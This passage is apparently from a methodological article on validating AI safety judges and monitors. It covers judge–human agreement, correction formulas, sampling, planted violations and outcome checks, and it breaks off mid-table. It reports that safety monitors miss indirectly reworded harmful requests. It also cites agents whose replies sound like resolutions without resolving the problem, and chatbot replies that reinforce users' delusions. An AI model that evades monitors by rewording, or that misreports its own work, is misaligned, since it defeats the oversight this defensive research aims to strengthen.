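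The researchers read some verdicts from another judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and found that it was better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting missing content. For instance, when the chatbot predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 in a single sentence with no caveat, the judge did not flag the missing warning, although its instructions covered warnings. The judge also rated one answer safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation, where it did detect the missing warning.

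Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they could measure how often the judges disagreed but not how often each judge missed a violation. When two judges give opposite verdicts under the same rule, at least one is wrong, but the results don't show which. Haiku may have wrongly flagged hundreds of answers, or the other judges may have passed hundreds of violations. Which is true depends on whether the rule forbids such advice altogether or only requires a warning, but the judges were asked only whether the response was safe.

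Developers often validate a judge on obvious harms. The six models would look fairly reliable on violence, so a developer might then use any one of them to check financial advice. The violation rate reported there would depend largely on which model the developer chose.

### Do newer and stronger judges miss less?

A judge can err towards false alarms rather than misses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that remember past conversations, checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts as a judge against those of people. On one set of 855 replies, the judge agreed with people 87% of the time. It caught 175 of the 177 replies that people called unsafe, but also flagged 112 that people called safe. The sycophancy judge in *The Granularity Gap* agreed with people more often, 96% of the time, but was much worse at catching violations, missing a third of them.

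Other judges make mostly the opposite error. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, judges reproduced human labels fairly consistently, but Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-centred model Fanar had more misses than false alarms under every set of instructions. With one set, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. Another judge in the benchmark had more false alarms than misses. A developer can't know which error a judge makes more often without counting both.

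Some newer judges agree closely with human raters. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with one annotator, who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The kappa was considerably higher than the 0.7 that many published judges reach, and agreement held up across languages. A current frontier model may also be unaffected by the apologies that swayed GPT-4 Turbo, since all the models in that test are now at least two years old.

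Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of recent frontier judges, with poor results. Their main judge was Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities. On a public test set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard confidently missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If Llama-Guard-3's errors were independent of Jev's, the two would have shared about three misses.

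Lee and colleagues then had two people label 200 replies from a model trained against Jev, including many that Jev had passed. They found ten harmful replies among those Jev had confidently called safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same ten, and each caught only one. A team that consulted a frontier model only when Jev was unsure would not have sent it any of the ten, and sending them would seldom have helped.

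With only ten replies, a judge that catches 39% of such cases would still catch at most one about 5% of the time. The replies were also chosen because another judge had missed them, so the result does not show that frontier models have a sensitivity of 10% in general. The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21, and none of the ten replies was called harmful by both. Some of the "misses" may therefore be borderline replies that the frontier models judged correctly.

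The test with clinicians O and G has a similar problem, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 looked worse against O's labels than against G's. So most of the evidence against recent frontier judges comes from cases on which people disagree. Clear-cut violations with a known answer, such as the tenfold overdose, would give a fairer test, but Ghafouri used only open-weight models.

Frontier judges may well make fewer of the mistakes that depend on style or on the ability to follow a long record, but they can't fix failures caused by the system around them. A judge that receives only the final answer can't tell that a laboratory test was skipped if skipping it didn't change the answer, and a gate that doesn't use the judge's verdict will pass every defect the judge reports.

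## When is agreement with people good evidence?

Some outputs are harmful partly because of how people take them. If a chatbot tells a user that their accent sounds uneducated, the remark is demeaning because people who speak that way, and others who understand the context, find it demeaning. No laboratory test or system log could show that they are all mistaken. Informed human judgment comes close to defining what counts as demeaning, so an automated judge that reproduces it is measuring nearly the right thing.

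For other harms, the correct judgment depends on facts, such as whether instructions for making a poison work or whether an agent deleted a file. Reviewers could all agree that a deleted file is still there, and they would all be mistaken.

This difference changes what a team gains by adding raters. Suppose a remark counts as demeaning if most members of the group it describes would find it so, and 60% of them would. A random panel of three members would reach that verdict 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 would reach it 85% of the time. Larger panels are right more often because the majority view defines the right answer. In the experiment with white blood cells, adding voters made the misses worse, because whether a cell was cancerous didn't depend on what the students thought.

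Agreement with raters is good evidence only if the raters understand what they are judging. Three annotators in another country may all call a remark harmless because none of them recognises the slur in it. Agreement is also evidence only about harm that lies in people's reaction to a message. Raters can say whether a message is insulting, but they can't tell from the text whether reading such messages every day makes teenagers depressed.

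### Replies to people with psychosis

Many safety rules mix reaction, interpretation and fact. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations. They took 16 descriptions of patients from the clinical literature, had a model rewrite them as messages from the patients, and collected 64 replies from four chatbots. One patient claimed to have the power to grant wishes and said green shadows wanted to steal it. Llama advised this patient to set up a protective barrier against the shadows' curses.

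Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered every question for every reply. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with this consensus with a kappa of 0.75, Qwen with 0.68 and Kimi with 0.56. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74.

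These overall figures appear to pool the seven questions, which can inflate kappa. Suppose the answer to one question is "yes" for 90% of replies and to another for 10%. If a judge and a person both answered at random at those rates, they would agree 82% of the time on each question, and kappa would be 0. If the two questions were pooled, they would still agree 82% of the time, but each would say "yes" half the time, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.64.

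The results for single questions are more useful, and they vary widely. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 with people on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, and 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. Anyone can check the first by looking for the suggestion, while the second takes interpretation. A team could reasonably use these judges for the first question and keep people on the second, though both figures come from only 64 replies and might change in a larger sample.

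The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The study therefore supports the claim that Gemini applies the clinicians' written questions much as briefed laypeople do. Clinicians who read the replies themselves might answer differently.

Even perfect agreement with human raters would not show whether challenging a delusion does harm. One criterion marks a reply down for challenging the delusion, because this may drive the user to look for evidence that supports the delusion. But Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A challenge may be helpful from a therapist but harmful from a chatbot, though only evidence about patients could show that. The study also included no messages from people without psychosis, so it can't show whether a judge would wrongly flag a reply that helps a novelist develop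 the story of the green shadows.

### When low agreement is the useful result

Low agreement with careful experts can be stronger evidence than high agreement. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, then whenever the judge and the expert disagree, one of them is wrong. It follows that

disagreement − expert's error rate ≤ judge's error rate ≤ disagreement + expert's error rate

Suppose experts are wrong on 5% of a sample. A judge that disagrees with them on 30% is wrong on at least 25%, which is enough to reject it for most purposes. A judge that disagrees with them on 4% is wrong on at most 9%, which is reassuring about its overall accuracy but not about whether it catches rare violations.

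The experts have to be careful, because people tend to miss rare targets. If the experts miss many violations, a good judge will look bad.

A team should also compare the experts with each other. If the experts agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is probably at fault, but if they disagree with each other, the rule may be unclear. Before their main test, for example, Reese and colleagues tried their questions on three spare patient descriptions and rewrote the questions on which agreement among raters was poor.

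*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), gives a clear example of using human labels to identify bad judges. Dev and colleagues tried five ways of instructing five models to grade student essays, answers to biology questions, records of agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests from HarmBench. For HarmBench, three people had marked each reply as harmful or not, and Dev and colleagues added up the harmful marks to get a score from 0 to 3. They then measured the average gap between each judge's scores and the human scores, as a share of the scale.

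With the original rubric, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098 on HarmBench. After a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.436, worse than the 0.346 of Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. Four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with rewritten rubrics, which suggests they were giving almost every reply the same score. Without the human labels, a team might well have preferred the more detailed rubric.

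The good result is harder to interpret. An error of 0.098 could mean that GPT-4.1 was one point off on 29% of the replies, or completely wrong on about 10%. The average also doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A score of 1 means only that one person in three called the reply harmful. Dev and colleagues treat it as a partly successful attack, but that person could have been mistaken.

### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

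A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots flatters users more can tolerate many errors, as long as the judge treats both chatbots alike. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, show how to estimate whether it does, instead of reporting a single coefficient. Their framework breaks each score down into separate effects. For yes-or-no verdicts, it could take this form:

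ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + grader effect + chatbot effect + grader–chatbot interaction

Here *p* is the probability that a particular grader flags an output from a particular chatbot. The grader effect measures how strict the grader is overall, and the interaction measures any special leniency towards one chatbot. The table gives an invented example with two judges.

| | People flag | Judge that is stricter with both | Judge that is stricter with B only |
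|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The judge that is stricter with both chatbots multiplies each one's odds of being flagged by 2.25. It badly overstates how often they flatter people, but its flags still show that A is worse, by the same odds ratio as the human ratings. The judge that is stricter only with B has rates closer to the human ones, but it makes the two chatbots look the same. A developer might see this second pattern if the judge and chatbot A came from the same company.

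A single coefficient can also make a usable judge look worthless. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between people and the judge is below zero. The estimated effects show that this is because people gave higher scores throughout, with little sign that graders differed on particular questions. Removing this constant gap raised alpha substantially. If a judge scores every reply two points lower than a person does on a ten-point scale, the two never give the same score, but they put the replies in the same order, so a team can correct for the gap by moving the judge's threshold.

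All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how often real judges behave like this. A grader effect of zero means that the judge flags about as many outputs as people do, but it doesn't show that they flag the same ones. Two graders can each flag 20% of outputs with no overlap.

The method requires human labels for every chatbot in the comparison, since labels for chatbot A can't show that the judge is unusually strict with chatbot B. The behaviour must also be common enough to appear many times in each labelled sample. The method can't detect leniency that people and the judge share.

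### When more than one label is reasonable

"Nice work, genius" can be a friendly joke or an insult. A rater who sees only that line and has to apply a rule against toxic language might reasonably accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as the label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most validations use forced choice, where the rater must pick one label, so the results don't show which raters would also have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set, which contains every label the rater finds reasonable.

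In the paper's small example, 30% of raters find both labels reasonable for an item and split evenly between them when forced to pick one. The table completes the example and adds two invented judges. A judge's percentages describe its answers when a researcher asks it the same question many times.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" at all |
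|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge Y | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Judge X interprets the item exactly as people do, but always picks "not toxic" when it accepts both labels. Judge Y never accepts both. When raters and judges must choose one label, Y matches people perfectly and X doesn't, so a standard validation would select Y.

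Guerdan and colleagues instead compare how often people and the judge accept each label, and add up the squared differences. People accept "toxic" 50% of the time and "not toxic" 80% of the time. The total exceeds 100% because some people accept both. X has the same figures, so its distance from people is 0. Y accepts "toxic" 35% of the time and "not toxic" 65% of the time, so its distance is (0.50 − 0.35)² + (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.045. Using response sets, they would therefore select X.

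The choice matters when somebody uses the judge. Suppose a content filter for children blocks anything that at least 40% of raters would accept as toxic. The filter should block this item according to the human response sets, but it would do so only with X, not with Y.

Researchers can't detect the problem from forced choices alone. People would also pick "toxic" 35% of the time if nobody accepted both labels, or if 70% accepted both, half of those picked "toxic", and the other 30% accepted only "not toxic". The share who accept "toxic" would be 35% in the first case and 70% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, researchers can infer response sets from forced choices only if the rule specifies what to do when both labels are reasonable.

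Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of selecting judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They selected judges by various measures of agreement, then checked how well each one filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

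That figure is the worst case, and it depends on an assumption. The models' response sets were real, but the people in the existing datasets had given only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues therefore simulated the human response sets by varying how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

The simplest remedy is to improve the rule. A team can add a clearly defined "maybe", or tell raters to flag an output if any reasonable reading of it breaks the rule. Where that isn't possible, the team can collect response sets for at least part of the sample, though these take raters more effort. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of label were enough to choose judges almost as well as a full set would.

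They might have helped with clinicians O and G, who judged the same medical replies differently. If each had accepted the other's label on most of the disputed replies, a judge's disagreement with either of them there would hardly count as an error. But the method suits only rules that really allow several readings. A reviewer who knows no chemistry may accept both "dangerous" and "harmless" for a recipe only because they can't tell which is correct.

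### When experts are the best standard available

For some harms, expert opinion is the best evidence available. For example, researchers can't ethically send patients replies that reinforce delusions to see who gets worse. A judge that agrees with experienced clinicians may then be the best way to check millions of replies, especially if the realistic alternative is untrained raters.

The RAND report compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants who had no more than introductory biology. On answers to 48 biology questions, the assistants' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.187 of the scale, and GPT-4.1's differed by 0.120. After Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 0.015 and was not statistically significant, so the model was about as close to the experts as the assistants were. Scoring the whole set cost about 16 cents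 with GPT-4.1, compared with $240 for each assistant. On the student essays, GPT-4.1 was slightly but significantly closer to the experts than the untrained graders were.

Much of the expertise was already in the rubric. Biologists with doctorates had written a list of up to 22 points to look for in each answer, and the judge only had to find them. A judge doesn't have this help when experts can recognise a dangerous reply but can't write down in advance what makes it dangerous. The answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and a stronger one might go wrong in ways the lists didn't cover. Dev and colleagues ran no comparison with untrained people on HarmBench, and they advise developers to check a judge against specialists in the field before using it.

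A team should also make sure that no better standard than expert opinion exists. In the DNA-ordering test, biologists scored the agents' logs from 0 to 6, and GPT-4.1's scores differed from theirs by an average of 3.8% of the scale. But whether an order went through is a matter of record, so a program could check it without a biologist or a judge. Even where expert opinion is the best standard, a judge that matches it may not be good enough. If clinicians can't tell which replies will harm a patient, a judge that copies them can't either.

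### How far agreement goes

The table assumes that the raters suit the task and that the labelled outputs resemble those the judge will meet in use.

| Use of the judge | Kind of harm | How much agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking chatbots | Common, and depends on how people react, such as insults | A lot, if the judge is equally strict with every chatbot |
| Ranking chatbots | Common, and visible in the text, such as failing to suggest professional help | A lot, for the same reason |
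| Estimating how often a chatbot breaks a rule | Common, with many borderline cases | A fair amount, after a correction for the judge's strictness and a decision on how to count borderline cases |
| Checking replies to vulnerable users | Needs expert interpretation, such as reinforcing a delusion | Some, if the experts themselves labelled the replies, but not that the replies harm or help patients |
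| Checking dangerous instructions | Settled by whether they work | Little if the raters are laypeople, more if they are specialists who can tell |
| Checking what an agent did | Settled by records, such as a deleted file | Little, because the records are better evidence |
| Monitoring live traffic | Rare and severe, of any kind | Almost nothing about misses, unless the sample contains many such violations |
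| Rejecting a judge or rewriting a rule | Any | A lot when agreement is low, provided the experts were careful |

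## How can a judge be validated for rare, severe violations?

A team that can't rely on agreement can either use the judge's known error rates to correct its figures, or look for violations the judge missed. Correction takes less work, but it only improves the estimate of how common violations are.

### Correcting the flag rate

The outputs that a judge flags are the violations it catches plus its false alarms, so

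share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

A team that knows the share flagged, the sensitivity and the specificity can solve this for prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for disease screening in 1978, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its divisor is Youden's J.

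Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.2% of outputs. The estimated prevalence of violations is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%, so most of the flags are false alarms.

The prevalence estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.985 instead of 0.99, the top of the fraction becomes −0.003 and the estimate falls to −0.4%, which is impossible. Few teams could tell those two values apart. If a team checks 500 safe outputs and finds five false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the true prevalence could be anything from zero to 1.1%. Sensitivity matters less, since halving it to 0.40 only doubles the estimate, to 0.5%.

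Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026; not the Lee who tested Jev) apply the formula to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the flag rate. They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two chatbot answers, by correcting the win rates that GPT-4.1-mini gave to six models. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and intervals that wide would be useless for estimating a violation rate of 0.25%.

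Lee and colleagues also ask whether a team should use its human labels to correct the judge or just to count violations in a random sample. Correcting the judge is better only if the judge is accurate and the rate being estimated is not too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met this condition.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's flag rate on everything and adjusts it by the average difference between judge and human on a labelled random sample. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

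The table applies the published variance formulas to the judge in the example. It assumes that people label a random sample and that the judge has evaluated enough outputs for its flag rate to be known almost exactly.

| Method | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Count violations in the human sample and ignore the judge | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.5 times as many |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 times as many |
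| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.87 times as many |

When violations are this rare, the judge's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. Only the tuned method does better than ignoring the judge, by counting each flag as about a sixth of a violation. Rogan–Gladen would match ignoring the judge only if the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 1% to about 0.12%.

Rogan–Gladen has the practical advantage that a team can collect violations on purpose, since Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the labelled sample has a different prevalence. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the same outputs, which will contain hardly any violations. But Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled sample as on the outputs being measured, and judges that miss more violations when a reply takes the form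 of a story don't meet that condition.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The method converts the limit into a flag rate:

flag-rate limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × failure limit

With a limit of one violation in 1,000 outputs, the flag-rate limit for the judge in the example is 1.08%. A model with no violations would have a flag rate of 1.00%. If the team's estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the test can give the wrong answer.

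### One calibration for two models

Calibrating a judge means measuring its error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests what happens when one calibration is reused for every model. Part of the problem is visible in the formula, which divides by J. The variance of the estimate therefore grows as 1/J², so a judge with a J of 0.4 gives an estimate with about four times the variance of one with a J of 0.8.

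Fiedler compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. Two judges that graded the answers put Gemma well behind:

| Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Gemma minus Qwen, raw | Corrected with one shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 points | −33.0 points |
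| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 points | −21.8 points |

The correction made a wrong result worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. A shared calibration subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both models' measured rates and divides both by the same J, so it can enlarge the difference between the models but never reverse it. The published figures are consistent with a calibration based on Qwen's answers, since −12.7 ÷ 0.38 is about −33.

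Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but it left the Rogan–Gladen intervals about 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of about 14 points was roughly three times the true gap.

These judges were poor at biology, and a good safety judge should have a much higher J. The mathematics results are more worrying because the diagnostics looked acceptable. The two models were almost tied (a true difference of 0.3 points), and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

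### When the judge flags nothing

If a judge flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, which is never positive, so the estimate is zero or below whatever the true prevalence. Zhang and colleagues point out that this happened to the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*, whose gate failed none of 100 conversations while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because the gate gives the same result however many defects there are, no formula can recover the 23 from its output.

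They conclude that a flag rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, but a zero can be informative if a team has measured the judge's sensitivity separately. If a judge that catches 80% of violations flags none of 100,000 outputs, violations are probably rarer than about four in 100,000.

All these corrections also inherit the mistakes in the human labels. Suppose the judge in the example catches 80% of the obvious violations and none of the subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If the reviewers miss all the subtle violations too, the team will measure a sensitivity of 0.80 and estimate a prevalence of 0.25%, when the true sensitivity is 0.40 and the true prevalence is about 0.5%. More labels from the same reviewers would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

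### Reviewing what the judge passed

The most direct way to measure misses is to have people read outputs that the judge didn't flag. This avoids verification bias, but it takes a lot of reading. Suppose a judge screens 1,000,000 outputs and flags 10,000, of which people confirm 2,000 as violations. Reviewers then read a random sample of the other 990,000 and find no violations. The rule of three gives the upper 95% limit on the violation rate among the unflagged outputs.

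| Step | 300 reviewed | 3,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest violation rate among unflagged outputs (3 ÷ number reviewed) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Most violations missed (rate × 990,000) | 9,900 | 990 |
| Lowest sensitivity (2,000 ÷ (2,000 + missed)) | about 17% | about 67% |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a judge that misses five violations in six. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the team would need about 13,400 clean reviews. If the reviewers find one violation among 3,000 reviews, the best estimate of sensitivity is 86%, and the lower limit is 56%, down from 67% if they had found none.

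The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists in the clinic did, 3,000 reviews count as only 2,100, and the lower limit when they find no violations is 59%.

Sensitivity to severe violations is much harder to establish. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 confirmed violations are severe. After 3,000 clean reviews, the judge could still have missed 990 severe violations, so its sensitivity to them could be as low as 2%. Raising that lower bound to 67% would take 300,000 clean reviews.

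### Sampling where violations are likelier

A team can find more violations with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious outputs at a higher rate. Each output gets a known chance of selection, and the team divides each sampled output's contribution to the total by that chance. A violation from a group sampled at ten times the rate counts a tenth as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

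*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and a language model then labels the sampled posts. The risk score does not affect the label. In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples that used risk scores as in samples weighted by views alone.

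Dobi and colleagues have people review a random part of each sample, so their estimate of the model's error rates applies to the same mixture of posts as the prevalence figure. They publish that figure uncorrected unless the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example with a flag rate of 1.2%, the false-alarm rate is 83% of the measured prevalence.

Weighting the sample too heavily by risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, adding the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few unlikely selections dominated the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes dividing the outputs into groups first and weighting within each group,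 to protect against a badly calibrated risk score.

Pinterest's system measures prevalence, but the same method can find violations a judge missed. Suppose a second classifier picks out 10,000 suspicious outputs from the 990,000 the judge didn't flag. Reviewers read 1,500 of those and find 45 violations (3%), which implies about 300 misses in the group. They also read 1,500 of the other 980,000 outputs and find no violations. A random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged outputs would have contained about one of those 300 misses.

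The best estimate of sensitivity is now 87%, and the team has 45 real misses to learn from. But finding no violations in 1,500 reviews is still consistent with up to 1,960 violations among the unsuspicious outputs, so sensitivity could be as low as 47%. If the second classifier misses the same kinds of violations as the judge, those violations will be among the unsuspicious outputs.

In a related method, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a substitute model chosen to produce harmful ones more often, then reweights them by how likely the original model was to write each one. This can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer samples. However, a judge decides which replies count as harmful, so any kind of harm it never flags gets an estimated probability of zero.

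### Planting violations

For severe violations, a team can create the cases itself. A chemist can add a dangerous step to a harmless protocol, or an engineer can edit an agent's log to show a stolen password. The team knows the right verdict because it made the change, and it can make as many cases as its time and budget allow.

Each planted violation should come with its unaltered original, so that the team can subtract the judge's flag rate on the originals from its rate on the altered versions. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, some faults left the reply unchanged, and the flag rates on these from the judge that saw only the reply fell to 20–26% after an update to the software that runs the model. The difference from the originals was zero both before and after the update, so the drop did not mean that the judge had got worse at detecting these faults.

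Planted violations may be unlike real ones. Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk for 60 conversations and used fixed rules to find its mistakes. The judge that checked every step had caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but it caught only 6 of the 13 that occurred naturally. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then given an answer that sounded like a resolution, a kind of failure the planting procedure never produced. Thirteen cases are few, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the drop in the catch rate from 88% to 46% is a good reason not to report the miss rate on planted violations as the miss rate on real ones.

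The kind of fault planted also affects how well a judge appears to perform. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, took correct solutions and planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula. Four model judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual errors as errors. A team that plants only faults that are easy to create will probably overestimate its judge.

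The answer key can also be wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in the records of trading agents and later found that some cases meant to contain one defect contained two. The original key penalised auditors for correctly reporting the unintended defect. The prompts also stated that exactly one record or step was defective, information that a monitor of live traffic never has.

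### Checking what happened

When the harm is an action, a team can often check the result without asking anyone's opinion. It can run the code, compare the files before and after, or search the server's log for a forbidden call.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 agent tasks. Its system records the agent's steps, the logs of the services it used and the final state of its environment. In 86 of the tasks, a program checks for specific forbidden actions. Over more than 2,000 runs by five models, the system found 27 safety violations. A language model judge, Gemini-3-Flash, missed 12 of them (44%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 63%).

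The judge had the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. When it also had the service logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two more false alarms. It saw the agent's steps but didn't reliably apply a simple rule to them, and it sometimes explained the agent's behaviour away. Ye and colleagues instead present the misses as a failure of grading that can't see those steps.

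*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found fewer disagreements of this kind, but typically the judge called a run safe while a rule-based check found an unsafe change, such as a leaked document. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check violations that tool arguments or changes in the environment can prove, and uses a model to judge only the cases that need interpretation.

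A program finds only the violations its rules cover. If a rule forbids sending a customer list by email and the agent posts the list on a public page, the program reports no violation. The 27 violations in Claw-Eval are therefore limited to those its rules cover, and the judge's miss rate on other violations could be higher or lower. Outcome checks also can't determine whether a reply is demeaning, and testing a nerve gas recipe by making it would be too dangerous.

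### Blind experts and second readings

Where interpretation is unavoidable, the best standard is usually the judgment of a specialist who hasn't seen the judge's verdict. People who see a model's answer first tend to adopt its mistakes, so hiding the verdict removes a known source of false agreement, and it takes little effort. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, compared its judge with independent expert labels for two agents on all 250 tasks that needed a judge. It reports precision and recall separately for 11 categories of task, which is far more informative than a single kappa, though each figure is rough because there are only about 23 tasks per category.

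Experts working blind still miss defects. Zhang and colleagues report that the two people who read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations disagreed on eight, and that in seven of those, one had found a real defect the other had missed.

The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate of how much both missed:

total defects ≈ found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common, so they found 16 between them and the estimated total is about 17. The formula assumes that they miss defects independently, so the true total will be higher if they tend to miss the same ones. A team can also directly measure how many violations its reviewers catch by planting some in their queue, provided the reviewers can't tell which ones are planted.

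Somebody has to reread outputs that both the judge and the reviewers called safe to find the violations they missed. This reader needs something the first reviewers lacked, such as training in chemistry, more time or the server logs. Otherwise they will make the same mistakes.

Rereading takes a lot of expert time for what it proves. Suppose a toxicologist rereads 300 of the 3,000 unflagged outputs that ordinary reviewers called safe, and finds no violations. If the ordinary reviewers can't recognise a working toxin recipe, only the 300 expert readings count, and the lower limit on the judge's sensitivity returns to 17%. The other 2,700 readings help only if the team has evidence that those reviewers can recognise such recipes.

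### New models and new wording

A miss rate measured on one model's outputs may not hold for the next model, or for the same content in different words. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% of the same requests when they were worded indirectly. A team can test for this by rewriting known violations, as Eiras and colleagues did. However, it can only test the changes it thinks of, and an attacker may think of others.

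The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a failed recheck. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which studies safety classifiers after their traffic has changed, requires a sensitivity of at least 76.05% and a false-alarm rate of at most 6.92%, within five percentage points of the original figures. One check of a base classifier passed with a sensitivity of 76.4% (95% interval 73% to 80%), and another failed at 72.3% (58% to 83%). Both intervals contain the 76.05% limit, so a team that looks only at the point estimate may reject a classifier that hasn't changed or keep one that has become worse.

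### What a validation report should state

Fiedler gives researchers a checklist for reporting judge scores: whether they corrected the scores, whether the compared models share a calibration, which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model. When sensitivity and specificity look poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable figure.

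If a judge has to catch rare violations, its report needs more detail about the violations it misses. The table shows what to include, using invented results for a chatbot monitor.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Miss rate for each type and severity, with a 95% interval | Insults: 10 of 200 missed, or 5% (2% to 9%). Working weapons instructions: 3 of 30 missed, or 10% (2% to 27%) |
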